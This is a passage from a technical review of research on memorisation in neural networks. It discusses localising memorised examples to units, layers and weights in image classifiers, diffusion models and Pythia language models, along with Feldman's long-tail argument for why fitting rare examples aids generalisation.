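Removing the highest-scoring units did the most damage. Wang and colleagues interpret this as support for earlier work in which memorisation helped self-supervised encoders on new tasks. A simpler interpretation is that the high-scoring units detect useful features. These units helped to classify house numbers more than random units did, even though the encoder had never trained on house numbers. Some of the lowest-scoring units may also have been nearly inactive, so removing them would have little effect. Doshi and colleagues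 found a different result in modular addition, where deleting the neurons that stored wrong labels left test accuracy high.

The score is more informative when used to compare two networks, because any bias in it affects both. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 with and without labels, and stopped the supervised training when the two networks reached similar accuracy. They defined a class version of the score, which uses a unit's average activation on each class instead of on each image. In the self-supervised network, most units in every layer scored higher for single images than for classes. In the supervised network, only a slight majority of units in the early layers did so, and most units in the later layers scored higher for classes.

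A class average can't exceed the highest single activation in the class, so a unit usually scores higher for single images than for classes unless it responds almost exclusively to one class. The self-supervised result is therefore unsurprising on its own, but the reversal in the supervised network is a real difference. That difference is consistent with the training objectives. A classifier needs the same output for every image in a class, so those images can share units, while self-supervised training rewards telling images of the same class apart.

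### Mislabelled images and the layers of a network

To test whether a unit is necessary, researchers need an example that the network must have memorised, such as one with a wrong label. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with 10% of the labels changed at random. They tested whole layers first, because earlier work had suggested that networks memorise in their last few layers.

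At every layer, the total gradient from the correctly labelled images was about the same size as the total from the mislabelled ones, although there were nine times as many correctly labelled images. A mislabelled image therefore contributed about nine times as much on average as a correctly labelled one.

While the network was learning the wrong labels, the two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 in every layer most of the time. The cosine would be zero if correct and wrong labels acted on separate weights, so the two groups must have been pushing many of the same weights in opposite directions. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that fitting wrong labels may not be benign in practice, although opposing gradients are compatible with benign overfitting. In the signal-and-noise model of Kou and colleagues, examples with flipped labels also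 subtract from each neuron's signal coefficient, and the network can still predict almost optimally.

Maini and colleagues took a fully trained network and returned one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. The network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before the 30th pass over the data. Yet when they returned one of the final layers to its weights from before that point, the network still gave most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures, and those that mattered for wrong labels mostly also mattered for correct ones.

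A stricter test was to reset one layer to its random starting weights, freeze all the others, and retrain the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the new layer had never trained on those images. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels. If the wrong labels did not return, that would not prove the original layer had stored them, because the retrained layer may simply have settled on different weights. The results were similar for correctly labelled but atypical images, where every layer could be replaced in this way.

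### Removing units until the answer changes

Maini and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of units whose removal changes the network's answer for one image. They used a greedy search:

1. For each unit, use gradients to estimate how much removing it would raise the loss on the chosen image without raising the average loss on the other training images.
2. Set the output of the best unit to zero. In a convolutional layer, this removes a whole channel.
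3. Repeat until the network's answer for the image changes.

They averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with slight random noise, to keep the search from exploiting networks' odd sensitivity to tiny changes. In a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, they had to remove an average of 5.1 units to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing fewer than ten units was enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on the other training images was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The units were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

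Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of units, scattered across the layers, hold the memory of a mislabelled image. Their experiment shows that a few units are necessary for the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that the memory is confined to them, because about 16 units were also enough to change the answer for a correctly labelled image, and that does not imply that those units contain everything the network has learned about the image's class.

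A mislabelled image may also need fewer neurons removed before the network's answer changes, because the rest of the network opposes its label. In the signal-and-noise model, an example's own noise supports its label, while the shared pattern supports a correct label and opposes a wrong one. Suppose the noise contributes 3 and the pattern 2. For a mislabelled example, the network gives the wrong label with a margin of $3-2=1$, and removing a little over a third of the neurons that store the noise changes the answer. For a correctly labelled example, the margin is $3+2=5$, and almost all the supporting neurons must be removed. The difference is about threefold, as in the experiment, even though in this model both examples' noise is spread over a large share of the neurons.

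The necessary units can't all be dedicated to single images either. CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels has 5,000 mislabelled images, and the ResNet-9 that Wang and colleagues used has 1,120 channels. If the network in this experiment was of similar size, each channel would on average be among the necessary units for about 23 mislabelled images. A single unit therefore usually couldn't be specific to one image, though a particular combination of units might be.

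The number of removals can be used to find mislabelled images. A randomly chosen mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 89% of the time. Simpler methods did about as well on the same comparison, with 87% for how late the network learned an image and 93% for how soon the network forgot an image when training continued without it.

### Giving the memories units of their own

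Maini and colleagues also designed a training method, *example-tied dropout*, that forces memories into chosen units. Ordinary dropout switches off random units at each training step. Example-tied dropout keeps a fixed fraction of the units in each layer always on and gives each training example a small, fixed set of extra units, some of which it shares with other examples. An extra unit is on only when the network trains on one of its examples. After training, all the extra units stay off.

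The following table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-9 before and after this final step, with 10% wrong labels in the training data. For the mislabelled images, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
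| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The networks retained very little memory of the wrong labels. A network that had memorised none of them would still match some by chance when it misclassified an image. On CIFAR-10, with 82.7% test accuracy and errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, it would match about 1.9% of the wrong labels, compared with the observed 3.1%. The same estimate gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, both close to what Maini and colleagues found.

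The always-on units still memorised some examples, however. On CIFAR-10, they correctly classified 90.8% of the correctly labelled training images but only 82.7% of the test images. This gap of about eight points, down from about 21, implies that the network still got some training images right only because it had trained on them. Many of the correctly labelled images that it got wrong after the final step were ambiguous or unusual, and such images can matter for new data too. Switching off the extra units raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%, but both figures come from the same specially trained network, so they don't show a gain over ordinary training.

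The separation became less complete when the always-on part of the network was larger. With the larger of the two sizes of extra set, increasing the always-on fraction from 10% to 60% raised the share of surviving wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%, and accuracy on the correctly labelled training images from 86.9% to 95.0%.

Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep most of its memory of wrong labels apart from what it needs for new images. It doesn't show that ordinary training does this, because the method forces the separation and ordinary training doesn't. Every image trains the always-on units, but an image can change an extra unit only if that unit belongs to its set. Each extra unit must still serve hundreds of images or more on average, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a network of this kind has at most a few hundred channels in a layer. Maini and colleagues also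 trained comparable networks with standard dropout and with a fixed set of missing weights. Those networks fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels and had no designated units to switch off.

### Models that reproduce training images

Image-generating models sometimes produce near-copies of training images, so researchers can test directly whether removing units stops the copying. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that individual neurons are responsible for memorised images in text-to-image diffusion models. These neurons are in the layers through which the text prompt influences the image. Switching them off stopped the model from reproducing the training images, with little effect on the quality of its other images.

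A neuron that is necessary for reproducing one memorised image needn't be specific to it. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) searched for such neurons separately with different groups of memorised prompts, and found nearly the same neurons each time. If each image had its own neurons, the searches should have found different ones. Pruning the neurons they found reduced copying in two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

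*Finding DoRI* (2025) calls the locality of these memories an illusion. It reports many artificial inputs, different from the original prompt, that make the model produce the same memorised image. These inputs produce very different activation patterns in every type of layer tested. Removing the neurons that are active for the original prompt therefore stops that prompt from retrieving the image, but other inputs can still produce it. The neurons in *Finding NeMo* may well be necessary for the prompt to retrieve the image without being where the model stores it.

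Some more recent work localises memorisation in larger components. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces it to a few attention heads, which are groups of units that determine how information moves between parts of the input. These heads contain 61.4% of the neurons that the NeMo method finds, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. The two methods therefore seem to pick out overlapping parts of the model, though the percentages are hard to judge without knowing what share of all neurons the heads contain.

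UnitMem has also been tested more directly in image generators than in encoders. In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) studied models that generate an image piece by piece. They gave each model the beginnings of training images and counted how many it completed almost exactly. Halving the weights of the 10% of neurons with the highest UnitMem scores reduced this count from 672 to 110 in one model, and halving those of the top 5% reduced it from 75 to 26 in another.

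The quality of newly generated images also fell. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, rose from 1.97 to 2.58 for the first model and from 1.48 to 5.12 for the second. Any loss of quality can easily spoil an almost exact copy, especially a loss as large as the second model's. Kasliwal and colleagues compare the altered models with the originals. Comparing them with models that had equally many random neurons weakened would show how much of the reduction depends on the score. They also found similar distributions of high-scoring neurons whether they used 1% or 20% of the training images. As with the encoders, this would be surprising if most of those neurons were tied to single images, since a 1% sample would leave out nearly all of those images.

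### Removing a tiny share of a language model

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights that verbatim recall depends on. They used the Pythia models, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they selected 32 memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 memorised passages that occur at most five times, and 64 passages that the model hadn't memorised.

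Researchers scored each weight by how much changing it during training on a passage would lower the model's loss on that passage. They summed the scores over all 64 memorised passages and over successive stages of training, ranked the weights, and set the top ones to zero in the final model. In the model with one billion parameters, removing about 0.002% of the eligible weights, fewer than 20,000, stopped the model from recalling any of the passages exactly. The loss on other passages rose by less than 0.1. Scores from an early stage of training also worked, but required removing about ten times as many weights.

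This result is striking, but exact recall is easy to disrupt. If a change to the model leaves each token with a 90% chance of still being right, only about 3% of the passages will have all 32 tokens right. Before Eichin and colleagues removed anything, between 10% and 20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised already failed the test on their system, probably because of tiny numerical differences. A model that no longer recalls a passage exactly may therefore still contain most of its text.

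Because the ranking combines all the passages, the experiment also can't show whether each passage depends on its own weights. Some evidence suggests that the passages depend on a shared mechanism. In the same model, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 passages recallable, while the loss on other text rose by about 0.25. One head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages. It more probably does something the model needs to retrieve any of them, such as copying information from earlier in the text. Zeroing a single head was also enough to disrupt recall in the smaller models, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

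Updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned about frequently repeated passages, especially in the lower layers, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For passages with few copies, updates from other data were on average nearly at right angles to the directions that mattered, and did little damage. The proofs of benign overfitting in two-layer networks rely on a similar near-orthogonality. The Pythia developers didn't release part of the training algorithm's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues had to estimate it, which may have biased these measurements somewhat.

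### Is the neuron the right unit?

The Pythia experiment removed individual weights and attention heads, not neurons, and most of the removed weights were in attention layers. So although it removed few weights, it doesn't support the idea of one neuron per memory. Other studies give more direct reasons to doubt that idea.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models that learn to calculate and also memorise some wrong answers. An early version of the model correctly answered nearly all the problems with wrong labels, while the final version gave the memorised wrong answers. Replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from the early version showed which neurons the wrong answers depended on. These neurons were already taking part in the calculation. One responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and still did so after memorisation, except that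 its activation on one memorised problem had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. The wrong answer thus depended on small exceptions in many general-purpose neurons, much as fitting wrong labels did in the ReLU networks for modular addition.

Text adds a further difficulty because a passage isn't a single item. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that certain tokens at the start of a passage trigger later ones, and the model's general knowledge of language fills in the gaps. The model then doesn't store the whole passage in any single place.

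Some researchers look for directions in the weights that involve many neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) concludes that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed. But it links reciting memorised text to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and finds that these directions are concentrated in some early and late layers.

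*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with images of random noise, which it could only memorise. The method ranks directions in a layer's weights by how strongly they affect the network's predictions, and keeps only the top ones. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network was nearly as accurate on photographs as before but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept, so the method couldn't separate them. Random noise is easier to separate in the first layer than a mislabelled photograph would be, because it looks nothing like a photograph.

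Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, derive a formula for the part of a layer's weights that serves a chosen set of inputs. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the sums of $xx^\top$ over the layer's inputs for the chosen data and for the rest, that part is

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+\big(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-\big)^{\dagger},$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. Subtracting $W^+$ changes the weights of every neuron that responds to the chosen data. If the inputs are orthonormal and the chosen data are a single example $x_i$, it removes exactly the component $w_j\cdot x_i$ from each neuron $j$ and leaves the responses to all other examples unchanged. In the two-layer theory, the memory of an example consists of exactly these components, which may be spread over many neurons.

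In practice, Kwon and colleagues mostly remove whole classes or concepts. Subtracting the part for one CIFAR-10 class made a classifier fail on that class while it stayed accurate on the other nine. They also removed a set of training facts from a language model with about a billion parameters. Its score for exact memorisation fell to 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best of the step-by-step retraining methods, although several of those methods better preserved the model's other abilities. These experiments don't establish how well the formula isolates a single example in a deep network, where the inputs to a layer overlap heavily.

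## When fitting single examples improves predictions on new data

In the signal-and-noise models of benign overfitting, the noise in one example never occurs in another input, so fitting it can be harmless but doesn't improve predictions on new data. A method that doesn't interpolate can do just as well on the same problems. These models explain why interpolation can be harmless, but not why accurate image classifiers fit nearly every odd-looking training image. Feldman's proposed explanation is that some odd-looking examples resemble future inputs, and a learner can't tell in advance which ones.

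### The long-tail argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in one kind of setting, and many of them are rare.
2. A learner can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it. Fitting that example then helps it label the others.
3. In a training set of $n$ examples, many subpopulations occur exactly once. Call their examples singletons.
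4. A singleton doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is. The subpopulation may make up about $1/n$ of all inputs, or it may be so rare that it will practically never occur again.

Fitting a useless singleton doesn't raise the error here, but ignoring a useful one does, so the best strategy is to fit them all. If the other examples can't predict a singleton's label, fitting it is memorisation in the leave-one-out sense.

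In the simplest version of the theorem, every subpopulation is a single point with a fixed label. The learner knows how the frequencies are distributed but not which point has which frequency. For any learning algorithm $A$,

$$\text{err}(A)\ \ge\ \text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\big],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

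Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen point, and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach. A point of frequency $\alpha$ occurs exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a point that has occurred once. Each mistake on a singleton adds $\tau_1$ to the expected error.

If some labels are wrong, each mistake on a singleton adds less error on new data. The added error is multiplied by a margin, which is how much more likely the observed label is to be right than any other label. Suppose random labels replace 20% of the true ones, and nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label. The margin is then 0.8, so the learner should still fit every singleton, including the mislabelled ones. In a common subpopulation, however, the other examples reveal the right label, and fitting a wrong one can do harm.

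Real images almost never repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the theorem to subpopulations of similar inputs. The extra error from not fitting an example then also depends on how strongly fitting it affects predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. Nearest-neighbour rules show this effect when subpopulations form tight clusters, and so do certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. For deep networks, the effect is an assumption. For a neuron to produce it, the component stored along $x_i$ must also respond to other inputs in the subpopulation, which happens only if they share part of what looks like noise unique to $x_i$.

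### A case with 1,000 examples

Feldman illustrates the argument with two frequencies, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, and two equally likely labels. For $n=1{,}000$, the formula gives these figures:

| | Frequency 1/1,000 | Frequency 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of all inputs | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons | 184 | 500 |
| Error added by guessing on them | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

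The best possible error is about 34%, because the learner has to guess on every subpopulation missing from the training set. Guessing on the singletons as well raises it to about 43%. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore nearly three quarters of the 684 singletons with almost no increase in error. Without that knowledge, it has to fit all of them to be sure of fitting the 184 useful ones.

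The result depends on many subpopulations having frequencies near $1/n$. If ten subpopulations of 5% each replaced the 500 in the first column, almost all the singletons would come from the second column. Guessing on all of them would lose only 0.025 points.

Many natural frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. If the frequencies of 50,000 subpopulations follow this law, and a dataset has 50,000 examples in ten classes, about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning that no other example comes from the same subpopulation. An algorithm that does no better than chance on singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

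### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real networks. They had trained networks on random subsets to estimate leave-one-out scores, and they used the same networks to estimate the *influence* of each training image on each test image, which is how much training on the first raises accuracy on the second.

Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included mislabelled images.

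The theory also predicts that individual memorised images should affect predictions on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang counted pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in the pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
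| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all the drop came from the 888 paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. By comparison, training on a random 70% of the images lowered accuracy by between 3 and 4 points. However, they had chosen the removed images for their influence on this test set, so accuracy would probably fall less on a new one.

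Some of the pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4, which make up less than a fifth of all the influences, almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. In the remaining pairs, the two photographs looked alike but mostly came from different sets. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) recovered the same influential pairs on CIFAR-100 with a method that needs much less computation. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) also found near-duplicates among the influential examples in CIFAR-10. The pairs are therefore reproducible, but the strongest ones provide little evidence about rare subpopulations. In language tasks, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) also found that removing the most memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

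As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

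### Suppressing memorisation during training

Feldman's theorem implies that any method that limits memorisation lowers accuracy on long-tailed data, mostly for rare groups. Arpit and colleagues had found that regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, could make networks worse at fitting random labels without lowering their test accuracy. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks were still memorising, because they fitted nearly every true label in the training data but got at most 78% of test images right. He also cites results for differential privacy, which strictly limits memorisation. It lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, but only from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST. The noise that private training adds may explain part of the loss.

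A more direct test gave mixed results. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a fixed random label and added an output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. They trained only this extra layer on the random labels, yet it got about 70% of them right on ImageNet. They then penalised the rest of the network for producing features that let the extra layer predict the random labels.

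On the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet, and it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Part of the CIFAR-100 drop came from test images that nearly duplicate training images, since the penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without them. On a version of ImageNet with few images for many classes, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

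These results suggest that memorisation helps most when data are scarce, and that suppressing it can help when data are plentiful. But the penalty on the final features also moved memorisation into earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network but test accuracy didn't improve. The gain on ImageNet therefore can't come simply from memorising less.

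Becker and colleagues also argue that a leave-one-out score measures how unusual an image is, and misses memorised images that have a near-copy in the training set. On CIFAR-100, the scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often the extra layer predicted an image's random label. However, features can identify an individual image even when the network would have predicted its class without training on it. Becker and colleagues' penalty therefore suppresses more than the memorisation of class labels, and its effect on ImageNet doesn't contradict Feldman and Zhang's removal experiments.

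### How well the premises fit real data

Nobody can directly count the real subpopulations that occur once, because what counts as a subpopulation depends on which inputs the network treats as similar. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear whether the theory's settings carry over to typical datasets. The pairs above give an indirect estimate. About 0.3% of MNIST test images, 2.6% of ImageNet's and 7.7% of CIFAR-100's depended noticeably on exactly one memorised training image. The effect seems real but varies a lot between datasets, and near-duplicates inflate the CIFAR-100 figure.

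More data removes the need to memorise only if it doesn't also bring new subpopulations. In the Zipf example, guessing on singletons adds about 7 points of error. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same 50,000 subpopulations reduces this to about 3 points, and with a hundred times as many, practically no singletons remain. But if the number of subpopulations also grows a hundredfold, the added error is still about 5 points by Feldman's formula.

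The fourth premise would fail if a learner could separate useful singletons from mistakes and outliers. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, agrees with Feldman that mislabelled examples and rare valid ones are statistically indistinguishable at training time. Maini and colleagues tested scores that, given a mislabelled image and a random correctly labelled one, identified the mislabelled one about nine times in ten. But most correctly labelled images are typical, and the premise concerns the rare ones. Outside information could help more. For instance, a large collection of unlabelled images would show which kinds of image are common enough to matter.

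The second premise is too strict when rare inputs consist of familiar parts. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study labels that are sums of contributions from an input's features. If a training example contains several common features and one rare one, the learner can subtract the known contributions and attribute the remainder to the rare feature. They prove that the smallest-norm linear solution learns some features from a single occurrence in this way if most examples contain at most one rare feature. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error on a new input that combines $t$ such features is at most about $\sigma^2t$.

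Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up the values of three images, mostly handwritten digits. Some training inputs included a character from another dataset, and each kind of character occurred only once. Networks that processed the three images separately could find the sum for new inputs containing two of these characters. Networks that processed them as a single picture did much worse, as did networks whose weight decay was strong enough to prevent memorisation. A memorised example can therefore help with inputs outside its own subpopulation, if the network's structure allows it to reuse the example's parts.

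### When memorised exceptions protect a bad rule

Feldman's theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption would fail if most training photographs showed cows on grass and camels on sand, but the background in later photographs had nothing to do with the animal. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, built artificial data like this, in which the background matched the class in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the animal.

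When the inputs had no private noise, the model learned the background first, and its errors on the exceptions then made it learn the animal. With private noise, it used the noise to fit the exceptions, which removed the errors that would have made it learn the animal. Early neurons likewise stop competing neurons from growing by removing the errors that would drive their growth. Bayat and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with enough data and weak regularisation, predictions on new inputs follow the background.

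Their remedy gives more weight to examples that a network would get wrong without training on them. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. Memorising exceptions can therefore hide a rule that fails for a minority, even when average accuracy is good. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the remedy also changes how much each group counts in training.

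### Networks that memorise without a shared pattern

Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, and the networks gave different predictions for unseen images. Across many sets of starting weights, the predictions for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. If the networks had all assigned each test image the label of the closest training image, using some shared measure of similarity, their predictions would have matched.

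This doesn't refute the second premise of the long-tail argument, which requires a memorised label to affect predictions only on inputs very similar to its example. Most test images have no close match in the training set, and Attri and Guth don't report results separately for those that do. They also trained networks on images made of random pixels, where no test image resembles any training image. Those networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as if each had chosen its labels independently. Networks trained on photographs with random labels disagreed less, and near-duplicates could account for some of that difference.

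Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network has to be to fit its training set within 100 passes. As they increased the number of examples $n$ from 3,125 to 50,000, the required width grew roughly as a power of $n$. With a fixed batch size, the exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 means a constant number of weights per example. As the dataset grew, random labels on photographs needed slightly fewer weights per example, while random pixels needed the same number or more. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once. Wider networks may also train faster, so the exponents don't measure how much a network could store with unlimited training.

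The time to memorise random pixels fell as the dataset grew, following a curve of the same form as for random labels, $a+b/n$, with a slightly lower $a$ of about 29 passes. Extra examples can therefore speed up memorisation even when the inputs share no visual structure. But when Attri and Guth increased the batch size along with the dataset, the advantage for random pixels disappeared at larger sizes, so part of the speed-up may come from the extra updates per pass.

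### When an interpolating network can generalise

Even when a perfect rule exists, fitting every training example doesn't guarantee that a network has learned it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, study data with two classes, where inputs from different classes are always at least a fixed distance apart. They prove that, for most such distributions and any number of examples $n$, some network with roughly $\sqrt n$ weights fits the whole training set but labels at most 51% of new inputs correctly. They build this network to give wrong answers away from the training points. They also show that any method that limits networks to a fixed width fails on some higher-dimensional distribution, however much data it has.

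Very small networks that fit every training example can be guaranteed to generalise. Let $K$ be the smallest number of weights that can fit a training set of any size from a given distribution. Every interpolating network with at most $K$ weights generalises once $n$, the number of training examples, is of order $K^2$, up to logarithmic factors. No interpolation method can guarantee generalisation on all distributions from far fewer examples. The small networks have fewer weights than training examples, so they aren't overparameterised in the usual sense. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find them in general.

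Yu and colleagues give an efficient method that uses more weights, up to order $n^2d$ for inputs of $d$ numbers. It covers the training points with regions that each contain examples of only one class, and labels every new input in a region with that region's class. This builds in the second premise of the long-tail argument, since a single example can determine the label of inputs near it. The method generalises once the training set has an example near almost every part of the distribution, which for some distributions requires exponentially many examples in the dimension. On CIFAR-10, it was no more accurate than a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which the guarantee doesn't cover.
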